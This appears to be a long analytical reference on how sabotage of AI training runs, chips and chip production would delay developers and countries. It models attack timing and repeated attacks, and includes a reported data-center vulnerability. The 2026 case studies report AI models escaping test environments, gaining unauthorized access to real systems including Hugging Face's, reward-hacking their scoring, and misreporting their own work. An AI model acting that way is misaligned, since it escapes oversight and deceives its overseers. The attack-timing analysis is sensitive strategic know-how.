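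The post is about legal limits on training compute. Under such a limit, developers keep their chips and can buy more, so they may be able to improve their models very quickly once the limit ends. This unused potential is called "overhang". An attack that destroys only a training run also leaves some overhang, because the developer still has its chips and researchers, but an attack on the chips leaves much less. AI Impacts thinks overhang clearly doesn't apply to measures that make compute more expensive, and destroying a developer's chips has a similar effect.

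A developer with all its chips can return to its old path only if it also has the methods it would have had by then. AI Impacts considers how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. If software improves 3× a year, four-year-old methods would have delivered about 1/81 of the effective compute. In the earlier research equation, the effect of a temporary stop in experiments fades with time, but only if experiment compute returns to its planned level.

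Whether the delay lasts also depends on how large a jump a developer can make between runs. AI Impacts again gives two extremes. In the first, developers can turn money efficiently into compute, and capability depends on compute alone. In the second, extra spending achieves almost nothing once a run is much larger than any before it. A sabotaged developer could go straight to the largest run its chips allow in the first case, but would have to increase the size of its runs gradually in the second.

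AI Impacts expects a run of 10^28 operations to go better if the developer has experience from a run of 10^27 a year earlier. Marin's run illustrates why, since its worst problem appeared only partway through training. A developer that skips a size may first meet such a problem on its most expensive run. But an attack late in a run doesn't erase the experience gained from it, because the engineers have already seen nearly everything that went wrong.

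A developer that loses a training run also loses the benefits of a finished model, which would earn revenue, attract investment and researchers, and produce training data, for instance through conversations with users. AI Impacts thinks these feedback loops speed up progress on balance, which makes it less likely that the developer fully returns to its old path.

For a delay of a few months, most of these effects are probably small. A large data center takes about two years to build, so revenue lost this summer would barely change how many chips the developer has next spring. Losing staff could matter sooner, since researchers can leave within weeks. An attack might also bring the developer more money. AI Impacts says a "Sputnik moment" could make a government suddenly drop its limits on AI, and a foreign attack could easily have that effect.

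### Skipping a model

A developer that loses a training run can cancel that model and go straight to its larger successor instead of repeating the run. The capabilities expected from the cancelled model then arrive late, but those expected from the successor arrive almost on time.

This example adds a second run to the six-month case. A developer plans two runs on the same cluster. The first, smaller run lasts from January 1 to May 1, 2027, and the second, larger run from July 1, 2027, to January 1, 2028. An attacker destroys the first run on its last day, and the developer can't train again until July 1. Software improves 3× a year, and each run keeps the methods it started with.

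If the developer cancels the first model, it can start the larger run on July 1 as planned and finish on time. The capability expected from the first model arrives late, but perhaps not much later than if the developer had repeated the lost run. With July's methods, the larger run matches the lost run's four months of effective training by about September 10, when a repeat would also have finished. A partly trained large model is usually somewhat worse than a finished smaller one that used the same compute, so the developer may have to wait beyond September 10, but no later than January 1.

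If the developer repeats the lost run first, it starts the larger run on September 10. By then its methods are better than those it would have had in July, so the run takes 4.9 months instead of six.

The delay is longer if the developer needs the first model to prepare the second, for example to write training data. If this preparation still takes the two months originally planned, the larger run starts on November 10 and takes 4.0 months. In the worst case, the methods for the larger run also depend on the first model and are delayed as much as it is, so the run takes the full six months.

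| What the developer does | First capability (planned for May 1, 2027) | Second capability (planned for January 1, 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the first model | Between September 10 and January 1 | January 1, on time |
| Repeats the first run, then starts the second at once | September 10 | February 6, 1.2 months late |
| Needs the first model for two months before starting the second | September 10 | March 12, 2.4 months late |
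| Has to wait for the first model to develop its methods too | September 10 | May 10, 4.3 months late |

The top row is the case where the developer returns to its old path, and the bottom row is the case where it stays behind. Both seem too extreme for a leading developer today. Such a developer has earlier models that can write training data, and its researchers can improve methods without the lost model. But some of the preparation for the larger run would probably have relied on that model. One to two months seems a reasonable guess for the delay to the second capability.

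Skipping works this well only if the developer can train again before the larger run is due to start. If the outage lasts until October 1, the larger run starts three months late, takes 4.6 months and finishes around February 17, 2028, about a month and a half behind schedule.

It also doesn't make up for the delay in reaching a threshold that the first model would have crossed. If that model would have been the first able to do AI research on its own, a rival state would care mainly that this ability was delayed from May to September or later.

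### Several developers in one country

A country reaches a capability when the first of its developers does. Suppose the leader would have arrived a time *m* before the runner-up, and an attack delays the leader by *d*. If the attack doesn't affect the runner-up, the country's delay is

min(*d*, *m*).

So an attack on the leader can delay the country by at most its lead over the next developer. More generally, if developer *i* would have arrived at *T*ᵢ and the attack delays it by *d*ᵢ, the country arrives at the earliest of the dates *T*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ.

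Suppose a country has three developers that would reach a capability on March 1, May 1 and September 1. The table shows how long the country is delayed if an attacker destroys a four-month training run on its last day, either at the leader alone or at each of the two fastest developers. In both cases, software improves 3× a year.

| Idle time after the attack | Delay to each developer hit | Country's delay if the attacker hits the leader | Country's delay if the attacker hits the two fastest |
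|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.3 months | 2 months | 4.3 months |
| 18 months | 18.5 months | 2 months | 6 months |

Idling the leader for 18 months instead of two doesn't delay the country any further, because the runner-up reaches the capability on May 1 either way. If the attacker hits both of the fastest developers, a short outage delays the country by as much as it delays the leader, since the leader still reaches the capability before the third developer does on September 1. A long outage delays the country by six months, because the third developer then gets there first.

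This calculation assumes that other developers carry on as before, but they may not. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this disclosure prompted the company to investigate its own tests. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it later paused part of its training. After a serious attack on one developer, others would probably stop to check their own systems.

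If the runner-up loses time *d*₂ in this way, the country's delay is the smaller of *d* and *m* + *d*₂. With a margin of two months, a one-month security check at the runner-up would raise the country's delay from two months to three. The runner-up may also lose time if it had been learning from the leader's models. But it could gain time by hiring the leader's staff, or by getting more chips if the government pooled the remaining ones.

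### Current gaps

The margin between the leading US developers is small. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists September 2026 scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If we assume, only for this conversion, that the best score rises by 10 to 20 points a year, the two-point gap equals about 1.2 to 2.4 months of progress.

Which model leads also depends on the capability. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but it scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. If an attacker had destroyed every copy of GPT-6 Astra that week, the best released US model for software engineering would still have been available.

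These scores cover released models, and developers may have better ones. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses a model that Anthropic described in August as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use. A foreign attacker that judged the margin from public benchmarks could pick the wrong target.

The gap between the US and China is larger but harder to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) put US total computing power at about ten times China's and estimated that this gave the US a lead of one to two years. The estimate assumes that neither country has much better methods than the other.

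Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, which suggests a shorter lead. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek make some of the leading open-weight models, so the gap between the two countries' released models may be under a year, at least for those skills. The real gap may be larger, because benchmarks can overstate a follower's abilities.

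The gap may also change with US export policy. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In it, the US adds 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggles chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. Allowing sales of advanced chips to China would cut the US advantage to about twofold. If the time gap shrinks with the logarithm of the compute advantage, and a tenfold advantage means a lead of one to two years, a twofold advantage means a lead of only about four to seven months.

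| Gap | Estimate | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US developer to the runner-up | About 1 to 2.5 months (September 2026, converted from index scores) | How much an attack on one developer can delay the US |
| US to China | 1 to 2 years (2025, based on compute), possibly less | How long the US would have to be delayed to lose its lead |
| Closed models to open-weight models | 6 to 7 months (October 2026, cyber capabilities) | How long until anyone can download a comparable model |

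By these figures, a Chinese attack on a single US developer would remove only a small part of the US lead. To remove all of it, China would have to delay every US developer ahead of its own best developer, and by close to the full length of the lead.

A US attack on a Chinese developer would face a similar problem, and open weights make it worse. A company that lost its model could download a competitor's open-weight model and continue training it. Open-weight models also limit the damage to a country that loses all its closed models, provided it still has chips to run the open ones. The limit of 6 to 7 months may then be too low, because open-weight developers would no longer have the newest closed models to learn from.

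### How methods and models spread

A developer recovers faster if it can use other developers' research. Even if its own experiments have stopped, it can still read what other companies publish, so its methods may keep improving at part of the usual rate. Astral Codex Ten argues that most advances in the US or China quickly spread to the other country or are stolen, and finds no strong evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones. If that is right, an attack on one developer's research would slow its methods less than the research equation implies, because the equation counts only the developer's own experiments.

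Methods also spread when people change jobs. According to Astral Codex Ten, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion, which suggests how much their knowledge is worth to a competitor. After an attack, researchers with nothing to train might move to the runner-up, which would hurt the company they left but help the country recover. If the runner-up is about to begin a four-month run and the new staff bring methods that are 1.5 times as efficient, the run takes 2.7 months, and the country gets the capability 1.3 months sooner.

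Stolen weights save even more time, because the thief doesn't have to train anything. If another group already has a copy, destroying the original doesn't eliminate the capability. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a developer that lost most of its chips could still use a surviving copy. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts post estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but that the finished model could run on about eight.

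Developers have recently made theft harder. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. Encryption should stop a thief who gets only the files, but it also gives a saboteur the keys as another target. A developer that loses the keys can't use any of the checkpoints they protect.

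### Interruptions in 2026

A real interruption could in principle show which model of recovery is more accurate, but AI Impacts doubts that there are good historical examples. A good example would be a technology in which something like training compute kept growing until an outside event stopped the growth. The closest recent cases in AI are interruptions that developers chose themselves, mostly because of safety concerns.

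| Interruption | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undoes three days of training on Mythos Preview, February 2026 | None announced | Released in April 2026 |
| OpenAI pauses some training and slows GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | None announced | Released on September 3, 2026 |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier reinforcement learning, August 2026 | None announced | Most of the training had resumed by August 31, 2026 |
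| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October 2026 | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, 2026 |

OpenAI's August pause followed an internal test in which several of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

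OpenAI was also slowing development of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the release date was already unclear before then. OpenAI released the model on September 3, but without a planned date, nobody outside the company can calculate how late it was.

We could have learned little about sabotage even from a published schedule. OpenAI kept its checkpoints, so it had no work to redo, and the pause itself should have delayed the affected models by at most about two weeks. Release schedules often change by that much. Part of the wait was also for safety tests of an existing model, which delayed its release but not the date when OpenAI first had the capability. The run on hold may have affected only later models.

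This case offers more useful evidence about the burden of tighter security. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving its work into more secure environments. It also estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. A sabotaged developer would probably take similar measures, and some of the delays and extra compute use would continue after training resumed.

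GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the four cases with a planned date. OpenAI had aimed to release it in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal). The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Instead of releasing it, OpenAI decided to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

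OpenAI seems to have skipped the shelved model. That model was due sometime in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, between two and a half and seven weeks later. OpenAI kept releasing cheaper models in the meantime. Keverenge (2026) mentions GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*.

But those weeks are not an effective delay, because OpenAI already had GPT-6.1 Astra's capabilities in September and kept them after shelving the model. Sabotage would have destroyed the model, whereas OpenAI could still study the shelved one, reuse its training data and perhaps build GPT-6.2 Astra from it. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have been due in November all along, in which case skipping its predecessor didn't speed it up.

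Outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6.1 Astra, because GPT-6.1 Astra has no public scores. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, compares GPT-6.2 Astra with the older released model, GPT-6 Astra, and reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 Astra got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks.

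Anthropic's August pause overlapped with OpenAI's. For several weeks, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practices) on unreleased models. It was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) had suggested that OpenAI's pause could put the two companies on different release schedules.

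In mid-September, OpenAI led Anthropic by two points on Epoch AI's index. Nobody knows what the gap would have been without the pauses, so we can't conclude from this lead that they were harmless or that they canceled out. The usual pace of progress is also too uncertain to use for estimating that gap. METR estimates Anthropic's recent speedup at 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to detect the loss of a few weeks.

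Earlier in the year, in April, Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because faulty ones were arriving faster than staff could fix them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after repairs. This slowed one kind of research, but the repairs may have made later training more productive, so it is unclear whether the overall effect on capability was positive or negative.

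The February case is the closest to sabotage, because Anthropic deliberately discarded finished training. During reinforcement learning, Mythos Preview had begun to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, for instance by writing notes to an imagined reviewer. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, changed the environments and continued. This lost three days of training, plus whatever time the changes took. We can't tell from the model's release two months later whether Anthropic made up those three days.

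## A model of how long strikes on computing capacity would delay the US and China

No developer lost its chips in the 2026 interruptions, so estimates of the effect of losing a lot of computing power have to come from models. A 2026 paper simulates the delay for a whole country and concludes that attacks on computing capacity alone would set the US or China back by very roughly one to five years, and that a country determined to continue would still reach superintelligence.

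### How the simulation works

The simulation starts with a target in effective compute for each of two milestones from the AI Futures Model: an AI better at AI research than the best humans, and superintelligence. A country reaches a milestone when it can train a model with that much effective compute.

A target of this kind, such as a model with ten billion times GPT-4's effective compute, can be far beyond what chips alone could deliver. More and better chips will probably supply a factor of no more than a thousand by 2030, which leaves a factor of at least ten million for software. An attack on chips directly reduces only the hardware factor, but it also slows the research that improves the software.

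The simulation next forecasts each country's capacity. It takes the growth of the world's AI computing power from a forecast by Romeo Dean, then uses Epoch AI's data to estimate each country's share and how that share is divided among clusters. The data on China are limited, so China's share comes from separate estimates.

A model of software progress, also from the AI Futures Model, calculates how fast developers improve their algorithms from their computing capacity. As in the research equation, developers with more compute for experiments improve them faster.

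Finally, the simulation removes some of a country's computing capacity from a chosen date onward and recalculates when the country reaches the target. The effective delay is the difference between the new date and the original one. The scenarios differ in how much compute the country loses, whether chip production also stops, whether the losses continue, and whether the country pools its remaining chips.

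### Results by scenario

In the mildest scenario, a country loses between 50 and 90 percent of its existing compute once, and deliveries of new chips continue as planned. Even a 90 percent loss hardly changes the date of superintelligence.

The author finds that a loss of chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long as a single loss of existing chips does, assuming it removes over 90 percent of new compute for years. But the delay is that long only if production stops early. It shrinks to almost nothing if production stops around the time powerful models start to appear, because by then the country has installed most of the chips it needs.

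When a country loses both its existing chips and the production of new ones, the peak delay is not much longer than when it loses production alone. But a late attack on both still causes a substantial delay, unlike a late attack on production alone.

Continuing losses cause the longest delays. In this scenario the country first loses 90 percent of its compute. Production then falls sharply, and the country keeps losing 90 percent of the few new chips it still receives.

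A simple calculation, which is this reference's own, reproduces most of this pattern. Suppose a country's capacity grows by a factor *G* each year, and it reaches a capability as soon as its capacity reaches a certain level, *T* years from now. If it loses a share *f* of its current capacity and new chips still arrive as planned, it reaches that level late by

delay = ln(1 + *f*·*G*^(−*T*))/ln *G*.

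The capacity needed for the goal grows with *T*, so losing a fixed number of chips matters less the further away the goal is. The table uses a tripling of capacity each year, about the rate at which the world's capacity grew in 2025, and leaves out software.

| What the country loses | Delay if the capability was 3 months away | 1 year away | 3 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of existing chips | 3.5 months | 1.7 months | 0.2 months |
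| 90% of existing chips | 5.7 months | 2.9 months | 0.4 months |
| 90% of new chips | 13 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| 90% of both | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| 90% of both, then 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 50 months | 50 months | 50 months |

If a country's stock of chips triples every year, two-thirds of the chips it will have in a year don't exist yet. Losing 90 percent of today's chips therefore removes 30 percent of next year's planned capacity and 10 percent of the capacity planned for the year after.

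Lost production has the opposite effect. The shortage starts small and grows with each missed delivery, so it matters most when the goal is far away. If a country loses 90 percent of both its existing and its new chips, it always has a tenth of its planned capacity. If that capacity was planned to triple each year, the country is 25 months behind.

In the continuing scenario, the country eventually has about a hundredth of the planned capacity, which doubles the delay. The table assumes that production never recovers. Epoch AI estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five years, so this assumption is a fair approximation for the shorter delays but too pessimistic for the 50-month ones.

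The simulation differs from this table mainly because it includes software progress. Researchers keep improving algorithms on the surviving chips, which shortens the delay, but a shortage that lasts for years also prevents a lot of research. This probably helps explain why the difference in delay between losing existing chips and losing chip production is larger in the simulation than in the table.

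### The headline figures

Three sets of figures for the delay seem to conflict. The summary suggests one to five years. In the results section, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. In a comment elsewhere, the author describes a severe case with a delay of about 7.5 years, which falls to six months as the attack gets closer to the date when superintelligence would have finished training.

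These figures are compatible because they apply to attacks of different severity at different times. In the comment, the leading developer loses 90 percent of its present and future compute, and chip production stops. If this happens early, the delay is 7.5 years for both the US and China. The same losses cause a much shorter delay if they happen later, and in the last year the delay stays within the three-year limit.

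The summary's range of one to five years roughly covers the middle of the results. It leaves out the most severe early attack and, probably, most single losses of existing chips. If the peak delay from lost production were five years, the peak from a one-time loss of existing chips, which is nearly ten times lower, would be a little over six months. The delay from such a loss would therefore probably be months, so the summary's range is misleading for that case.

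One reason the delay falls so steeply as the attack comes later is that the country has less left to do. If a tenfold cut in compute makes progress about six times slower, as the earlier estimate suggests, a developer 18 months from its goal would need nine years and arrive 7.5 years late. A developer five weeks from its goal would arrive about six months late. These delays closely match the author's figures, but this is partly luck, since the sixfold estimate compares the developer with one whose compute has stopped growing.

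The second reason is that progress speeds up when AI takes over AI research. The simulation assumes such an intelligence explosion. A country with a tenth of its planned effective compute is two years behind if effective compute is growing tenfold every two years, but only six months behind if it is growing tenfold every six months.

In the AI Futures Model, timing also matters a lot when a country loses no chips. With one developer's settings, superintelligence normally arrives 1.33 years after AI can fully automate coding. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, that interval alone lasts well over five years.

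No scenario stopped a country permanently, because research continues on whatever chips survive and researchers keep the methods they have already found. *Against racing to AGI*, which does not use a simulation, similarly argues that a permanent halt is implausible but that sabotage could delay the most advanced systems.

### Pooling the surviving chips

After a large attack, a government could take over the country's remaining chips and give them to its leading developer. The simulation assumes that this developer gets 90 percent of the surviving compute and of any built later. The developer also stops serving customers, which had taken up 37 percent of its compute, and uses all its compute for R&D.

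If the government does this in the same month as the attack, it nearly cancels the delay from losing both existing chips and chip production. After milder attacks, the leading developer can end up ahead of its original schedule.

For example, suppose the leading developer has 20 percent of the country's compute, an illustrative figure. If it uses 37 percent of that to serve customers and the rest for R&D, its R&D uses 12.6 percent of the national total. An attack then destroys 90 percent of the country's chips, and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of what is left, all for R&D. The developer now has 9 percent of the original national total for R&D, so its R&D compute has fallen by 29 percent instead of 90 percent.

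In this example, the developer loses R&D compute only if the attack destroys more than 86 percent of the country's chips. If the attack destroys half of them, the developer has 3.6 times as much R&D compute as before, while the country's other companies lose nearly all of their compute.

The effect on the delay is just as large. If the country loses 90 percent of both existing and new chips and capacity grows threefold a year, the delay is 25 months, as in the table. Pooling cuts it to less than four months, because the leading developer then has 71 percent of the R&D compute it had planned. If the country loses only production, the developer has more R&D compute than planned for the first 2.8 years, so any capability due in that period could arrive early.

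Pooling helps less if the leading developer already has a large share of the country's chips. If it had half of them instead of a fifth, and lost 90 percent of its own chips while the rest of the country lost 90 percent too, it would still be about 14 months behind even with pooling. The leading developers' share has been growing, so pooling may do less to offset an attack in 2029 than it would today.

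It would also be harder in practice than in the simulation. The surviving chips would be of several types, in many buildings, and under contract to other companies, so moving the work could take months. A developer would struggle to use them together for one large training run, but it could more easily spread out experiments, which use much more of its R&D compute than final runs do. A developer that stopped serving customers would also lose most of its revenue, making new chips harder to pay for unless the government covered the cost.

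When a developer speeds up after an attack, it is also debatable whether the attack was the cause. A government could pool its chips at any time, and if it had planned to do so anyway, the attack would only leave it fewer chips to pool. An attack speeds up the victim only if it leads a government to do something it would otherwise have done later or not at all. The author thinks this is a real possibility, because the worries that lead one state to attack would also lead the other to take control of its AI industry.

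### How the assumptions affect the result

The simulation assumes that investment continues on schedule after an attack. The author acknowledges that investors and insurers would probably become more cautious, and that a government might or might not make up the shortfall. If total investment fell, the true delay would be longer than the simulated one.

A single attack that destroys 90 percent of existing chips, as in the table, has little effect in the long run only if the construction boom continues. If construction goes as planned, the attack delays a capability that was one year away by 2.9 months. If the attack also halves later construction, the delay is about nine months.

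Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors expand in tenfold steps. If so, that boom may slow down even without an attack, and an attack shortly before investors commit to the next step could stop it altogether. Slower growth would also lengthen the delay from any given loss. If capacity only doubled each year, the 2.9-month delay would become 6.4 months, and the 25-month delay from losing 90 percent of both existing and new chips would become 40 months.

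Another assumption is that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. The LSTM experiments described earlier suggest that this is often false, since the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. A country that had lost most of its chips would have to train smaller models, so it would benefit less from such algorithms. This assumption therefore also makes the simulated delays too short.

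A country that lost 90 percent of its chips would need to use the rest ten times as efficiently to regain its earlier effective compute. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies regularly find methods that save compute. Many save a factor of about 1.2, some a factor of 2, and a very few a factor of 10. The country could recover with three or four discoveries that each save a factor of 2. If each saved only a factor of 1.5 on its smaller clusters, it would need almost six. This shortfall is probably smaller for methods that work at any scale.

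The continuing scenario also extrapolates the software model furthest, because capacity ends up about a hundred times lower than planned, while the poll of AI researchers covered only a tenfold change. If research becomes nearly impossible below some minimum number of chips, the delay could be far longer than the simulation indicates.

The treatment of past training could cause a larger error. The AI Futures Model, which supplies the simulation's software model, normally uses the formula criticized earlier, in which new algorithms also improve past training. If the simulation uses the same formula, it overestimates the progress of a country with few chips.

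Suppose a developer has done 10 units of training, adds 10 units a year and wants to reach 40 units of effective compute. Its algorithms become twice as efficient every year. An attack then cuts its training to 1 unit a year but, to keep the example simple, doesn't slow its research.

| How better algorithms count | Time to the target without the attack | Time with the attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
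| They improve all past training | 1.0 year | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |
| They improve only new training | 1.6 years | 4.4 years | 2.8 years |

The second method is more realistic and gives a delay more than three times as long. A developer that loses chips still has the models it trained on them as long as copies survive, so modeling the attack as a loss of 90 percent of past training would wrongly lengthen the delay.

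The figures for China are uncertain in a different way. The simulation starts from Zakaria and Corvino's estimate that China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. It lowers that share to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming the US will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.

Both figures are plausible, but they imply different gaps between the two countries. If China has 14 percent of the world's compute, the US could have at most about six times as much as China, even if no other country had any. If China has 9 percent, the US could have up to about ten times as much, which is close to the ratio Astral Codex Ten used. At threefold annual growth, the difference between 9 and 14 percent equals about five months of Chinese progress.

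If China has more compute than the simulation assumes, it is closer to superintelligence on the date of an attack. The simulated delay for China is then too long in most of the severe scenarios. It is slightly too short for a single loss of existing chips, because such a loss causes a longer delay when superintelligence is closer. Looser export controls would have the same effects, by giving China more chips before the attack.

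Because China depends on foreign chips, a loss of production meant to slow the US would also slow China by reducing the supply of chips it could buy or smuggle. China would therefore gain less time on the US than the length of the American delay.

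## Repeated sabotage, its timing and the size of a lead

An attack on one training run usually delays a developer by only a few months, though a large attack on a country's chips might delay the country by years. To hold back a capability for longer, an attacker would have to interrupt the developer's training repeatedly, and software progress would make each new training run shorter than the last.

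### Attacking more than once

Suppose an attacker destroys the four-month run and the next two runs, each on its last day, and the developer is idle for two months after each attack. Each attack delays the developer by the idle time plus the length of the next run. If software improves 3× a year, the three attacks add 4.3, 3.6 and 3.1 months, or 11 months in all. At 10× a year, they add a little over eight months in all. As better software shortens the runs, the delay from each attack approaches the two idle months.

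The attacker also has less and less time to act. With constant computing capacity and software progress of 10× a year, a run that takes four months today would take about 12 days if started a year from now and about 29 hours if started in two years. If the developer can always restart at once, an attacker that destroys each run just before it ends needs ten attacks in the first year and well over a hundred in the second. With software progress of 3× a year, it needs four attacks in the first year and 16 in the second.

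These are this reference's own figures, and they assume that every attack destroys every checkpoint. If one good copy survives each attack, the developer can finish the run in pieces. On the other hand, 10× a year is probably too fast for a developer with constant capacity, because research would slow without more compute for experiments.

Long outages make the attacker's task easier. If the developer needs two months for repairs each time, six attacks are enough in the second year even at 10×. But by the end of that year, the attacker would have less than two days after each restart to notice it and attack again.

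Some outages could last much longer than two months. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a possible attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. According to the report it covers, China would probably also delay shipments of replacement parts, especially if it thought the US was close to superintelligence. One or two attacks a year could then keep a site idle. However, the report redacts the details of the attack, so outsiders can't judge how realistic it is. A developer with other sites could also move its work to them.

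Software progress also makes a run easier to hide. After a year of 10× progress, the developer could repeat the four-month run in the same time with a tenth of the chips. A reader of Delaney's essay calculates that, with progress of 3× a year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $4 million in five years. The reader argues that a state could then train at a secret site, and its rival might not learn of the run until it was partly or completely finished. The reader expects sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most.

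An attacker gains much more time if it can also keep the developer's capacity low. The table shows how long the same run would take with all of the developer's chips and with a tenth of them. In the last column, research also slows to 40 percent of its usual speed, as the poll of AI researchers implies for a tenfold cut in experiment compute. Software then improves 2.5× a year instead of 10×.

| When the run starts | Full capacity | A tenth of capacity | A tenth of capacity and slower research |
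|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| In 1 year | 12 days | 4 months | 16 months |
| In 2 years | 29 hours | 12 days | 6 months |
| In 3 years | 3 hours | 29 hours | 2.5 months |

If research continues at full speed, cutting capacity to a tenth delays the developer by exactly one year. If research slows too, the length of the run takes two and a half years to return to four months and five years to fall to 12 days. During most of that time, a few attacks a year could be enough to stop the run. But the developer will keep receiving new chips, so the attacker would have to keep destroying them or stop their production.

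### Early and late attacks

An attack late in a run destroys more work than an early one, but the developer has also learned more by then. The table compares an attack after one month of the four-month run with an attack on its last day. In both cases, the developer is idle for two months and software improves 3× a year.

| | Attack after one month | Attack on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Training time lost | 1 month | 4 months |
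| What the developer has learned | How the run behaves at the start | Nearly every problem in the run, and whether the recipe works |
| Effective delay if it repeats the whole run | 2.0 months | 4.3 months |
| Effective delay if it can skip detours it has already met | 2.0 months | 3.7 months |

The last row assumes that the developer spends one month of the original run on problems it can avoid once it has met them, and that these problems appear only after the first month. A developer attacked early has yet to meet them, so they will still slow its next run. A late attack still causes a longer delay than an early one, but what the developer has learned reduces the difference from 2.3 months to 1.7.

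An attacker that waits may also miss its chance. The developer could fix the weakness the attacker planned to use, or copy the nearly finished model to another site. With the figures in the last row, waiting until the last day is worthwhile only if the attack is at least 55 percent as likely to succeed then as after one month.

A state also can't easily tell early on which run to attack. MIRI points out that developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and that later training can add a lot of capability. A state that attacks early may destroy an ordinary model, but if it waits until the model shows a dangerous capability, the developer may already be using a copy.

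If the aim is to prevent one particular capability, an attack on the last day of a run can come much too late. Suppose the developer starts a new four-month run a year from now, after software has improved tenfold. That run passes the original target after about 12 days, or somewhat later because the larger model is only partly trained by then. An attack on the last day would destroy a much better model, but by then the developer could have been using the original capability for about three months.

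### When a delay changes who is ahead

An attacker that keeps developing AI while its victim is delayed overtakes the victim only if the delay is longer than the victim's lead. Suppose the victim would reach a capability on March 1 and the attacker on August 1. An effective delay of 4.3 months postpones the victim's date to about July 10, which leaves it three weeks of its five-month lead. If the victim is idle for six months instead of two, the effective delay is 7.6 months, and it reaches the capability around October 19, more than two and a half months after the attacker.

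This example assumes that the rival arrives on August 1 no matter what happens to the leader. A rival that had been learning from the leader would slow down as it ran out of things to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a follower that advances through its own research, at a speed *a*, and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

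ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*.

The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. If the follower was keeping pace before the stop, catching up takes (1 + *u*)·ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the original lead. In Gan's main case, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. By the formula, a six-month stop by the leader would close about 69 percent of the gap.

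But the 12 months are an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan infers that about 80 percent of the follower's progress must come from diffusion, but nobody has measured this share. If it were 50 percent, the follower would need 8.3 months. An attacker that depends partly on its victim's research should therefore expect to need a delay of more than six months for a six-month lead, but how much more is unclear.

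Slowing the leader may not be enough for the follower to overtake it. In the simple version of Gan's model, the leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, the leader can slow to a fifth of its earlier speed, and its lead will shrink but never disappear. If a tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, as the forecasting estimate described earlier suggests, such a cut would put the leader just below that threshold, and the follower would eventually overtake it.

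Gan's more detailed version favors the leader more, because the pace of progress falls only with the square root of research compute. In this version, the leader stays ahead if it puts as little as 0.86 percent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

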